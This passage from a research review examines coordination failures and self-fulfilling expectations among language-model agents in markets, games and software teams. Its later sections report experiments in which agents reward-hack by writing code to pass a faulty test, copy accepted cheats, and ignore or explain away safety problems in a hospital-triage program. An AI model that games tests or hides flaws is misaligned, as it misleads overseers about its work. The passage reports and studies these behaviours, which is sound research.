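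Agents given a short history of alternating prices did worse than agents given no history. Liu and colleagues conclude that how a designer presents the past can influence coordination, even though past outcomes should not matter to a forward-looking agent that knows the payoffs.

This game cannot have both a high and a low equilibrium, because actual participation always rises by less than expected participation. If every agent expects ten more participants, joining becomes worth 10β more to each of them. Their personal values are one unit apart, so about 10β more agents join, which is 2.5 or 7.5 depending on β. At most, forecasts of a few neighbouring whole numbers, such as 37 to 40, could each prove correct if all agents believed them, depending on whether agents count themselves in the total.

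GPT-5 therefore had trouble finding the only equilibrium, and did not have to choose between two. Its larger errors under strong network effects are also partly to be expected, because an agent that misjudges the price or its own value by one unit, and reasons correctly from there, will misplace the equilibrium by 1/(1 − β) participants, which is 1.3 when β is 0.25 and 4 when β is 0.75.

A small change would turn the game into a test of belief-driven failure. If β were 1.5 and the price 60, no agent would join if they all expected to be alone, since the highest personal value is 49. But if they all expected everyone to join, even the agent with a personal value of 0 would gain 13.5 by joining. The tipping point would be about 20 expected participants. Experimenters could then add random forecasts, as Arifovic and Jiang did with people.

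### Agents that ignore the crowd

Evidence on herding seems to point the other way. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated an experiment in which 32 financial professionals in London had traded an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private signal that is right 70 per cent of the time, sees the earlier trades and may buy, sell or do nothing. A trader is in a *cascade* if it would take the same action regardless of its signal, and it is herding if that action also follows the majority of earlier trades.

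Hansen and Lee used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. On average, the models bought on good news and sold on bad news in 61 per cent of decisions in one version of the market and 97 per cent in another, compared with 46 and 51 per cent for the professionals. The models traded in cascades in at most 9 per cent of decisions, always against the crowd.

This independence partly reflects a mistake. In one case, the price stood at 62 after four purchases and one sale. Those trades were strong evidence that the asset was worth 100. A trader who took them into account would have valued it at 96 after a good signal and 83 after a bad one, and so should have bought either way. Claude 3.7 considered only its own signal, valued the asset at 70 or 30, and would have sold after a bad signal. In that version of the market, following the crowd was the most profitable choice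 in 37 per cent of the models' decisions, but they never did so.

In a later version of the paper, Hansen and Lee (2026) added an explanation of when herding would be profitable to the prompt. Cascades rose from 0 to 59 per cent of decisions, most of them herding, and average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15.0. They treat this change as a stand-in for the tuning that financial firms would probably do before using such agents. Agents that decide independently without the explanation may therefore stop doing so once firms deploy them.

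The 97 per cent figure also makes the agents look more logical than they were. When red stood for good news and green for bad, the share of decisions that followed the signal dropped to 51 per cent, and in a quarter of decisions agents did the opposite of what their signals implied.

Hansen and Lee suggest that AI traders could make bubbles less likely. Their experiment supports this for bubbles caused by copying, but it is weak evidence about self-fulfilling expectations, because trading in the experiment doesn't change what the asset is worth. Independence also helps only if agents have separate information. If they all received the same wrong signal to sell and followed it 97 per cent of the time, they would nearly all sell together.

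The experiment also did not test agents under stress. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) shows in a mathematical model that if agents defer more to one another when conditions worsen, they can fail together even without a shared shock.

These results differ from those of the bubble experiments partly because the agents received different feedback. Hansen and Lee's agents had access to past trades and their own earlier reasoning, but not to a running total of earnings, which would have exposed their mistake. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash began with an equally simple calculation, 3/0.05, but dropped it once their earnings showed it wasn't working.

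### Would newer models be safer?

Earlier work suggested that language models would calm markets. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that they mostly traded near an asset's fundamental value, in a type of experiment where people tend to produce bubbles and crashes. Ouyang and Sui used a similar market and found very large differences between models, including models from the same company. The table shows the typical distance of the price from 14, calculated from their figures:

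| Company | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 3.1 70B: 10.7 | Llama 3.3 70B: 0.2 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 7.0 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite: 0.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 4.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 5.2 |

Two of the three later models did far better, but Claude 3.7 did slightly worse, and Llama 4 Maverick, which is newer than either Llama in the table, was off by 2.9. Together with the results for GPT-4 and the recent Gemini models, this suggests that newer models tend to be better at working out what an asset is worth.

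That ability helps when there is one equilibrium and the agents can calculate it, but it doesn't let them predict which of two equilibria the others will choose. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra are newer than any model in these markets, yet the bank failed in all ten of their FRAIL episodes without commitments.

Shared forecasts among language models can move prices in a simulated market, in some cases to fifteen times the asset's value. But none of these experiments shows that shared forecasts can hold a market at a second equilibrium. The trading market and the participation game each had essentially one equilibrium, and in the market that allowed rational bubbles, most bubbles grew too fast for the forecasts to be correct. Tests on copies of a single model also don't show how that model will behave in a real market. For example, Gemini-3-Flash forecast exactly 60 in every round when it traded only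 with itself, but made bubbles sharper when it traded with Qwen.

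## Experiments with language-model agents: what could give them the same belief

A belief-driven failure requires agents to settle on the same expectation without agreeing on it. In several laboratory experiments, groups of people did this only after practice rounds in which a random forecast kept coming true. AI agents may need less preparation because many share a model, inputs or a record of past events, and even different models were trained on much of the same text.

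### Copies that answer alike

*Algorithmic monoculture* is the similarity of actions that arises when many agents run on the same or similar models. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) divides it into two parts. Primary monoculture is the similarity in agents' actions when they have no incentive to match or differ. Strategic monoculture is how agents adjust that similarity when they do have such an incentive, and only this part requires them to think about what others will do.

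To separate the two, the researchers put 12 open questions to 16 language models and 301 people, asking them for instance to name a city or a colour. Some only had to give a valid answer. Others earned a reward if their answer matched that of an unseen partner, or if it differed. Each model answered every question 50 times under each rule, with no memory of its other answers. The table shows how often two answers agreed, in per cent:

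| Pair | No reason to match | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14 | 31 | 3.5 |
| Two copies of one model | 58 | 72 | 27 |
| Two different models | 37 | 53 | 9 |

Copies of a model agree far more often than people do, even when agreement isn't rewarded. When it is rewarded, agreement rises to 72 per cent, partly because the models change their answers. Asked for any positive number, they chose the number 1 in 5.8 per cent of cases, but they chose it in 78.8 per cent when matching was rewarded. An agent that drops its usual answer for one it thinks its partner will find obvious is acting on a forecast of its partner's forecast, and self-fulfilling prophecies depend on forecasts of this kind. The models differed widely, however. Copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed with each other more than 90 per cent of the time under all three rules, even when they lost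 by doing so.

When two copies agree often, most of a larger group can be very likely to give the same answer. Suppose each of ten copies independently picks the most obvious answer with probability 0.85, and its other answers never match anyone's. Two copies then agree 72 per cent of the time, but at least seven of the ten pick the obvious answer 95 per cent of the time. If that answer were to reserve capacity early, seven copies choosing it would be enough to bring down the shared computing service in the earlier example. If two copies agreed only 31 per cent of the time, as people did, the chance of at least seven picking the obvious answer would be about 28 per cent.

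When Ballestero and colleagues raised the models' randomness setting to its maximum, agreement fell only slightly, and people still did better than the models when differing was rewarded. Giving the agents personas based on the human participants didn't help pairs of different models to differ, and it made them worse at matching. Having each model write a list of up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random worked better, with copies of the same model agreeing only 12 per cent of the time. The models therefore had enough answers to choose from, but without that procedure they kept returning to the same few.

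### The same model can still reach different conclusions

In these question games, every matching answer had the same payoff, so copies could not converge on a bad one. The ten agents face a harder choice, because the equilibrium in which all wait has the highest payoff, but the one in which all reserve is safer. *Focal points* are options that stand out enough for people to choose them without communicating. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one case mathematically. Players sort the possible outcomes into groups that seem interchangeable to them, and if only one outcome is in a group by itself, it becomes the focal point. In the ten-agent game, both equilibria stand out for the reasons above, so this reasoning doesn't select either.

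In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested copies of a model in games with this kind of conflict. They told each of 13 models that the other players were running the same model, and had them play a single round without communication. In the two-player *stag hunt*, hunting a stag earns the most, but only if both players do it, while hunting a hare earns less but is safe. A score of 0 matches the worse equilibrium, and 1 matches the best joint outcome. Two fairly small models, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B, scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in the stag hunt and in a similar game about contributing to a public good. Copies can therefore converge on the better equilibrium without communicating.

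They did much worse when the best outcome required them to act differently. Several models then scored below −0.5, where −1 is the worst possible result. In larger groups, with four to six agents in two teams and three possible actions, nearly every model did worse than the equilibrium benchmark in most games. The game most like the shared service was an exception. In that game, both teams earn a reward only if each reaches a target number, and scores ranged from −0.02 to 0.24. The team games did not include the two strongest models tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, because of the cost, so these results may understate what current models can do.

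Anand and colleagues found with their mutual-fund investors that a shared model and an identical prompt do not guarantee a shared belief either. Within the range where two equilibria exist, more copies of the model expected the others to stay invested as the fund grew stronger. Simpler agents learned a common response by trial and error, without any explicit forecast. They all redeemed when the fund's strength was below about 0.56, the point at which redeeming stops being the best choice for an investor who thinks each of the others is equally likely to redeem or stay.

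Agents can also be confident that they share an expectation when they don't. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* includes a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns them 10 and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can signal with a light without losing anything, but nobody has told them what the light means. She can also give up 5 to let Bob see the animal, which guarantees them a net gain of 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro as Alice reasoned that turning the light on usually means the cat, while GPT-5.2 as Bob said the natural convention was that it means the dog.

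GPT-5.2 coordinated worse when it was told that its partner was a copy of itself. As Alice, it had shown Bob the animal in about 75 per cent of cases. With that information, it did so in about 5 per cent, and it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, which gave Bob no information. This is miscoordination, not a belief-driven failure. Using the same model had not given the agents a common expectation, but adding the same short statement of general coordination principles to both prompts did. This largely fixed the problem, and the agents then consistently took the certain 5.

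### Expecting others to decide as you do

An agent that believes it resembles the others may reason differently from an ordinary player. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave models a score from 0 to 100 per cent for how similarly they and another agent reason. The two then played a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent gets more by defecting whatever the other does, yet six of the nine models went from always defecting at a similarity score of 0 to always cooperating at 100.

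Some of these models treated the score as the probability that the other agent would make the same choice, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. If that probability is b, cooperating is worth 2b and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when b exceeds one half. Kundu and colleagues used this reasoning to define a *similarity equilibrium* as an outcome that no agent wants to leave, even assuming that each of the others would, with probability b, leave too. This is the ordinary equilibrium when b is 0, but when b is 1 only the best outcome in which everyone acts alike qualifies.

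Suppose all ten agents reserve and one considers waiting. The service would hold if at least three of the other nine also switched to waiting. If each does so with probability b, waiting becomes the better choice once b exceeds about 29 per cent. Above that threshold, all ten reserving is no longer an equilibrium under this definition, but all ten waiting still is. Copies that reasoned this way could escape the bad outcome without communicating.

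Whether agents should reason this way is disputed, since one agent's choice does not cause another's. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity score, and in its written reasoning it tended to treat the other agent as a separate decision-maker. Kundu and colleagues cite an evaluation by Anthropic in which more capable models were more favourable to cooperative reasoning. They also found that similarity scores led to much less cooperation among three or more agents than between two.

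Models may also overestimate how similar they are to each other. After seeing another model's answers and reasoning, they rated the similarity highly even on a difficult exam where their answers often differed. An agent that relies on such a rating could wait because it expects the others to wait too, and get nothing.

### One identifier, four agents

Shared inputs can align agents even if they never think about one another. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (*Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, 2026) asked groups of four agents to choose separately whether to participate in a task. The group's loss was (f − q)², where f is the fraction that participated and q is the target fraction, here one third. Each agent's prompt also contained a random identifier unrelated to the task.

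The identifier was a long string of digits and letters that encodes a number. Dividing it by the largest possible value gives a fraction between 0 and 1, and GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash usually participated when that fraction was below q. Nobody had told them to use the identifier. About a third of random identifiers fall below one third, so the rule lets each agent participate at roughly the right rate. The trouble begins when four agents see the same identifier:

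| What the agents saw | Average loss |
|---|---|
| A separate random identifier for each agent | 0.04 to 0.05 |
| One random identifier for all four | 0.19 to 0.21 |
| Separate identifiers created in the same millisecond | 0.37 to 0.39 |
| For comparison: four independent choices, each with probability one third | 0.056 |

When four agents shared an identifier, they all made the same choice in 91 per cent of groups for GPT-6 Sol and 88 per cent for Gemini, compared with about 20 per cent expected from independent choices. If each agent participates with probability q = 1/3, the expected loss is q(1 − q)/4, or 0.056, when the four choose independently, and q(1 − q), or 0.222, when they always make the same choice. An operator who monitored only how often each agent participates would miss this increase, because that rate is the same in both cases.

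The identifiers in the third row began with their time of creation. In 2026 this puts the fraction near 1/157, so almost every agent participated. The identifiers differed only in parts that did not affect the choice.

Telling the agents to choose at random and independently of one another helped only partly. Groups of GPT-6 Sol agents with a shared identifier were still unanimous in 61 per cent of cases, and groups of Gemini agents in 69 per cent. Giving each agent its own random number worked. Ezaki and colleagues tested this with three models, and in all 768 answers the agents participated exactly when their number was below one third. The losses for GPT-6 Sol and Gemini fell to about the level of independent choices. Each agent needs a separate number, because a common one would probably have the same effect as the shared identifier. Using different models might not help much, because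 GPT-6 Sol and the Gemini models gave the same answer to the same identifier in more than 90 per cent of cases, but the researchers did not test mixed groups.

A shared identifier resembles a sunspot because it leads all the agents to act alike without affecting payoffs. But these agents don't need to expect the others to follow it, and the payoffs suggest that they didn't. If three agents participate, the fourth can reduce the loss from 0.44 to 0.17 by staying out. If three stay out, the fourth can reduce the loss from 0.11 to 0.007 by joining. Acting in unison is therefore not an equilibrium, because an agent that foresaw the others' response to the identifier would do the opposite. The agents also had no way of knowing that they shared an identifier.

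The same habit could do more lasting damage where agents benefit from doing what others do. If the ten agents used a shared job number to decide whether to reserve, each would be right to reserve whenever the number led the others to reserve. The habit would then persist even among agents that forecast well, although it began without any forecast. The ten agents might not pick up the habit in that game, because Ezaki and colleagues' prompt gave a target fraction, which gives an agent a reason to look for something random, and the ten agents have no such target.

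Shared random numbers can also be useful. In a correlated equilibrium, they can assign agents to different roles, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example where this raises two players' combined payoff from 9.33 to 10.5.

### A common past

Agents that interact repeatedly can develop a shared expectation that none of them had at the start. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) repeatedly paired agents at random and rewarded them for choosing the same name from a list. Each agent remembered only its own recent encounters, yet entire populations settled on one name. Some populations favoured particular names even though agents tested alone, without any memory, showed no preference between them. Testing a single agent may therefore not show which convention a group will adopt. A committed minority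 could also overturn an established convention.

All the names had the same payoff, so a population could not get stuck with a bad choice, but in a stag hunt it can. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) used a stag hunt in which each agent could choose the hare for a sure payoff of 2 or the stag for a payoff of 4, which it received only if enough agents chose the stag. The agents chose in turn and could read a public record of all earlier choices. A program secretly reversed some agents' choices, both in the record and in the actions the game carried out.

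In groups of five where three had to choose the stag for the group to succeed, the program's reversals cut the success rate from 97 per cent with one affected agent to 12 per cent with four. With four affected agents, the agents' original choices would still have succeeded in 78 per cent of rounds, so they remained surprisingly willing to choose the stag. However, games lasted at most four rounds, which left little time for pessimism to build up. Unaffected agents tended to choose the stag less often when the record showed fewer stags.

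That record was not a sunspot, because it accurately reported the actions that determined everyone's payoff. An agent that saw the others apparently choosing the hare had good reason to do the same. To isolate the effect of beliefs, an experimenter could show the agents a false record while still carrying out their real choices. If the agents abandoned the stag after seeing false reports of failed hunts, those reports would have caused the hunt to fail.

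### What models have read about AI

Shared training text may give agents the same expectations even if they run on different models and have never interacted. This could explain why, with no reward for matching, different models agreed on 37 per cent of the open questions, compared with 14 per cent for people. Similar training methods could also produce this agreement. The opposite readings of the light show that shared text does not lead models to the same convention in every case.

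Researchers also use "self-fulfilling" for a different effect of such text. If much of it describes AI systems as deceptive or hostile, a model trained on it may learn to behave that way. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2026) tested this by training language models on varying amounts of text about AI behaviour. More text about misbehaving AI made the models behave worse, and text about well-behaved AI made them behave better.

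This kind of prophecy comes true through training, so it can affect a single model that never meets another agent, and the developer can correct it by changing that model's training data. Retraining a single agent would not help in a belief-driven failure among interacting agents.

Training text could still contribute to a belief-driven failure. A model that has read many stories about AI traders panicking might expect other AI traders to panic, and sell before they do. Ballestero and colleagues found some evidence against a strong effect. When they told models that the partner was a person or an exact copy instead of "another LLM", the models' written reasoning about the partner changed considerably, but average agreement barely did. But the task was to name a city, which leaves little room for beliefs about panic. A better test would use a bank-run game and ask each agent to forecast withdrawals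 by human and AI depositors separately.

### The missing sunspot test

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have given language-model agents an irrelevant public announcement in a game with two equilibria. The designs economists have used with people would be easy to adapt.

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, Kundu and colleagues gave the models a similarity score and told them it came from comparing sequences of random die rolls or coin tosses, which reveal nothing about how anyone reasons. The prompt encouraged the models to consider whether the source was relevant, but Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated when the score was high. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly recognised the score as noise, but they still cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, when it reached 100 per cent.

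These models let a meaningless public number influence their choice, but a prisoner's dilemma cannot make a belief in cooperation self-fulfilling, because an agent that expects its partner to cooperate still earns more by defecting. The researchers also used similarity scores in a stag hunt, which has two equilibria, and low scores made models less likely to hunt the stag. But those scores were presented as measures of how similarly the two agents reason, so the models had grounds to take them seriously.

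Combining the two versions would come close to a sunspot test. Two agents would play the stag hunt after seeing a score that they know comes from dice. If both chose the hare when the score was low and the stag when it was high, and their recorded forecasts of each other changed in the same way, a signal without content would have selected the equilibrium. The experimenters would also need a condition that mentions a score without giving one, because merely mentioning a signal may change what a model does. In the prisoner's dilemma, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B cooperated in some cases after the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

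## Pipelines and teams: when effort pays only if others make it

Most of the agents so far have traded, withdrawn money or claimed a resource. Agents that produce something together face a related problem, because careful work by one may be worthless if another is careless. Economists study it with the *weakest-link game*, in which each player chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and receives

2 × (lowest effort in the group) − (own effort)

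| Lowest effort among the others | Payoff from effort 0 | Payoff from effort 5 | Payoff from effort 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 | −10 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

An agent does best to match the lowest effort it expects from the others, so any effort level from 0 to 10 is an equilibrium if all agents choose it. Each agent gets 10 if everyone expects full effort, but if everyone expects carelessness, they all choose 0 and get nothing, although the same payoffs would have supported full effort.

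An agent that raises its effort by one step gives up 1, and gets back 2 only if all the others are working at least that hard. The step is worth taking if the chance of that is above one half. When the others decide independently, an agent in a team of three must think each of its two partners at least 71 per cent likely to make the effort, and in a team of ten, 93 per cent. If the others are copies that all do the same thing, any chance above 50 per cent is enough, whatever the size of the team.

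Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, traces the idea to Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together. Bryant (1983), in *A Simple Rational Expectations Keynes-type Model*, used the same structure to explain how a whole economy can get stuck with too little demand. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) had groups of 14 to 16 students choose an effort from 1 to 7, with the same two-to-one ratio of benefit to cost as above. Crawford reports that 72 per cent of the students reached the lowest effort within ten rounds. When the experimenters made effort free, 96 per cent were choosing the highest effort by the fifth round. When they restored the cost, 84 per cent dropped to the lowest effort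 within five rounds, even though they had just seen one another work at full effort.

Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, reviewed the experiments that followed and concluded that such failures are probably the exception, both in and outside the laboratory. Pairs that stayed together reached the best outcome. Groups also did better when effort cost less, when the best outcome paid more or when they had more rounds to improve. In the two-player stag hunt, letting both players send messages eliminated the failures. Teams of AI agents are often small and can usually exchange messages, so this evidence is fairly encouraging.

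### A writer, a tester and a reviewer

Suppose three AI agents prepare a piece of software for a customer who requires correct code, a complete set of tests and a full review report. The weakest-link game applies to them as follows:

1. Each agent decides how thoroughly to do its part, without knowing how thorough the others will be.
2. The customer values the package only as highly as its worst part.
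3. Thorough work uses up computing budget, and each agent's score rises with the budget it leaves unspent.
4. A writer that expects shallow tests and a cursory review has no reason to spend its budget on difficult cases. The tester and the reviewer reason the same way, the package is poor, and all three have predicted correctly.

This happens only with particular rewards. A language model doesn't get tired, so it has a reason to save effort only if its training or instructions favour short answers or quick completion. *Everyone Contributes!* (2025), for example, trains agents with a reward that penalises each one for its own contribution, shares the gains from success and penalises everyone if the task fails. The agents' rewards must also depend on the joint result. An agent that writes code and is scored only on that code should be careful whatever it expects of the tester.

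In many real pipelines, stages also make up for one another's mistakes. If a good reviewer can repair bad code, the writer has more reason to be careful when it expects a careless review. The writer may free-ride on a careful reviewer, but an expectation that everyone will be careless would not be self-fulfilling.

The order of work also matters. If the tester can see how good the code is, and the reviewer can see both the code and the tests, the reviewer's best choice is to match the lower of the two efforts. The tester can foresee this, so it should match the writer's effort. The writer can therefore set the level for everyone and should choose 10. Pessimism is thus unlikely to lower effort in a pipeline where each agent inspects what it receives, as long as each agent trusts the next to respond sensibly. Agents that work in parallel, or whose shortcuts are hard to see, don't have this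 protection.

The analogy may also fail when one designer gives all the agents the same goal. If that goal is simply a good package, effort doesn't count against the agents, just as it was free for the students in the rounds where almost all of them chose the maximum. If the goal also includes keeping the team's total effort low, all the agents being careless is still an equilibrium, because one agent that works harder alone adds effort without improving the package. But the designer can escape this equilibrium by writing the required effort into every agent's instructions at once.

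### Teams that share a goal and still do badly

A shared goal doesn't guarantee careful work. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep costs low, but no program could do both. Programs built by a team of one manager and eight coders caught fewer cases than those built by a single agent running on the same model. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

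Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents kept to their assigned modules, seldom checked whether the whole program was safe, and often ignored or explained away problems they did find. This is nearly the reverse of the weakest-link problem, because an agent that leaves safety to its teammates expects them to take care, if it expects anything. Here that expectation would have been wrong. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent authorized to change any file.

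Flaws in training can also lead an agent to make little effort, even if it has no belief about its partner. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied a pair of agents that solved mathematics problems, one planning and the other working out the steps. During training, the second agent increasingly left its answers blank or just repeated the plan. They traced this partly to a formula that divided each conversation's influence on training by its number of turns. If two conversations earned the same reward, each turn of the shorter one usually counted for more, so the agents learned to keep conversations short. Removing the division reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

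In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents had instructions to maximise the group's revenue and could send one another needed information without giving anything up, yet some withheld or delayed it. Pessimism about teammates can't justify this, because a sender would have lost nothing even if its teammates did badly. So before attributing a team's carelessness to a self-fulfilling prophecy, an investigator has to show that the agents would have worked harder if they had expected more of one another.

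### Do games predict teamwork?

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) measured how 41 open-weight models played six economic games, including the weakest-link game with the payoff given above. Two groups of five played it for five rounds, and the lowest effort in either group counted for everyone. The models did well, with 64 per cent of play close to the best outcome. The researchers put the average effort of human groups at about 3 to 4 after five to ten rounds.

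They then had the same models analyse data and write scientific reports. Four teams of two or three agents worked in sequence under a shared budget, and each team could read the earlier teams' work and ask for corrections. Another language model graded the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness. After more than 17,000 runs, the researchers estimated how a model's play in each game related to its reports. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, that went with an increase of one standard deviation in each behaviour:

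| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort in the weakest-link game | +1.9 | −3.9 | −9.6 |
| Taking more from a shared pool in the "O-Ring" game | −2.3 | −16.2 | −23.2 |

Models that made more effort in the weakest-link game wrote slightly more accurate reports, but their reports were less complete and of lower quality. These results only weakly support using the game to choose models for a pipeline.

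The O-Ring result is stronger but hard to interpret. Players in that game take credits from a shared pool to improve their own work, and a group's output is the product of its members' quality. By the published formula, both groups succeed if all ten players take about 6 credits each. Taking much less makes the project fail, and taking more wastes credits. Taking nothing is also an equilibrium if everyone expects the others to take nothing, so the game allows self-fulfilling pessimism. But the worse teams may have run on wasteful models, which could explain the negative relation in the table without any pessimism.

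Kumar and colleagues claim only that play in the games predicts performance, not that it causes it. Each model has one score per game, so the comparison rests on 41 models, however many reports they wrote. The researchers controlled for size and three measures of ability, but models differ in many other ways. Scores in two nearly identical games about a shared resource also had large and opposite relations to report quality, which often happens when a regression can't separate closely related measures. The study also didn't record what agents expected of their teammates.

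### False signs of low effort

The stag hunt resembles a weakest-link game with two levels of effort, except that a group may succeed even if some members don't take part. In the earlier experiment by Liu and colleagues, success fell to 12 per cent when a program secretly reversed the choices of four of the five agents. The result looks like that of a group that has lost confidence and moved to the bad equilibrium.

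Liu and colleagues reject that reading. The hunt needed at least three agents to choose the stag. If all five choose it and the program reverses three of those choices, only two are left and the hunt fails, even if no agent's confidence has changed. The agents' original choices would usually still have succeeded, so the reversals mechanically caused most of the sharp drop. The agents' own behaviour changed much more gradually.

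Across the experiments, an unaffected agent was about 50 percentage points more likely to choose the stag when all the earlier reports showed stags than when none did. A simple rule predicted 83 per cent of these agents' choices. Under this rule, an agent treats the share of stags reported so far in the round as the chance that each other agent will choose the stag, and chooses the stag if success is then likely enough.

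With these payoffs, the stag is worth choosing if the hunt has at least an even chance of success. When three of five agents are enough, each of the others must choose the stag with a probability of about 39 per cent. If all five were needed, as in a weakest-link game, that probability would have to be 84 per cent, and the same false reports could do much more damage. The agents' instructions to help the group reach the best equilibrium may also have kept them hunting.

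The experiment doesn't establish how much the false reports themselves changed the agents' choices, because it included no groups of five without reversals for comparison and the agents always spoke in the same order.

### When a teammate's cheat is accepted

Carelessness can spread through a team even when others' carelessness doesn't make it more rewarding. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments in which about 20,000 AI agents worked on programming problems. One test in each problem expected a wrong answer, so a correct program failed it. The agents' instructions were to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified and not to write code just to pass particular tests. Writing such code is a form of *reward hacking*, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

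Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, which the software marked as accepted if they passed the tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. These figures are for GPT-5.6 Luna, which Vaid used in most of the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

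The software judged every submission separately, so an agent gained exactly as much by cheating whether or not its teammates cheated. This failure is therefore not belief-driven. An accepted cheat could still change an agent's view of what the checker would let through, or show it how to pass. Vaid varied the record to find out which of these mattered.

Much of the evidence suggests that agents copy a cheat because they learn from it what is allowed. Among lone agents that had seen no cheat, 30 of 68 cheated when told that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated. When the record showed an accepted cheat, 96 per cent of agents copied it. That share fell to 68 per cent when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater. Agents often gave the acceptance as their reason for cheating.

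Permission can't be the whole explanation, because 68 per cent is still a large share. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34 per cent of the agents that then saw those cheats still cheated. A visible cheat also shows agents a method that works, which an honest attempt can't do when every correct program fails. Showing lone agents a cheat without saying where it came from raised cheating from 4 to 12 out of 60. Plain imitation may also have contributed. All 84 agents copied a cheat when the record attributed it to a teammate, compared with 72 of 84 when the record presented the same code as their own earlier attempt.

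Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, against 2 per cent of the others. This pattern could arise if the agents had come to expect cheating and adjusted to it, but it could also arise from herding.

Expecting others to cheat could matter under different incentives. If an operator shut down any agent that passed fewer tests than most of the others, an honest agent would be safe if the others were honest but would be shut down if most of them cheated, so expecting cheating would become a reason to cheat. Experimenters could test this by giving agents the cheating method in advance and changing only the forecast of how many others will use it.

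The difference also affects which remedies work. When the record carried no labels, a chat message from an honest teammate that named the faulty test and repeated the rule cut cheating from 54 to 18 of 84 agents. When the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent still cheated after such a warning. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, which would correct the agents' information about what gets accepted. In a weakest-link game the agents have no such mistake to correct, and one careful agent among careless ones spends effort and gains nothing.

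### Overload that outlasts its cause

Shared computing services can also remain in a bad state after the original problem has gone, which engineers call a *metastable failure*. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes such failures as rare but a surprisingly common cause of widely reported cloud outages. A typical example is a *retry storm*, in which programs resend requests that were not answered in time, adding to the overload.

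Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, simulated a server that can process 35 requests per step and receives 30 new ones. Requests unanswered after four steps are sent again. Normally the server answers in time. After a large enough surge, the queue is so long that answers arrive late, and the server spends much of its time on copies of requests it has already answered. Once there is more than one copy for every six new requests, the total exceeds 35 per step and the queue keeps growing, even though the number of new requests has returned to 30.

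The same server under the same normal load can thus stay in either of two states, as in the ten-agent example. But the programs in this simulation resend requests on a timer, without forecasting anything, and would continue even if everyone knew the surge was over. Farahbakhsh and colleagues show that a mechanical change is enough to end the storm. Programs can wait longer after each failed attempt, or the server can handle new requests before repeated ones.

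Beliefs would drive the overload if agents sent extra requests because they expected congestion. Suppose 30 agents share a server that can handle 35 requests, and when overloaded it picks requests at random and drops the rest. Each agent can send its request once or send two copies straight away. If everyone sends one copy, all 30 get through and a second copy is wasted. If everyone sends two, 60 requests compete for 35 places, and an agent has about an 83 per cent chance of an answer with two copies, against 58 per cent with one. As long as the resources used by the extra copy are worth less than about a quarter of the value of an answer, each agent is right to send two, and the congestion they all expected occurs.

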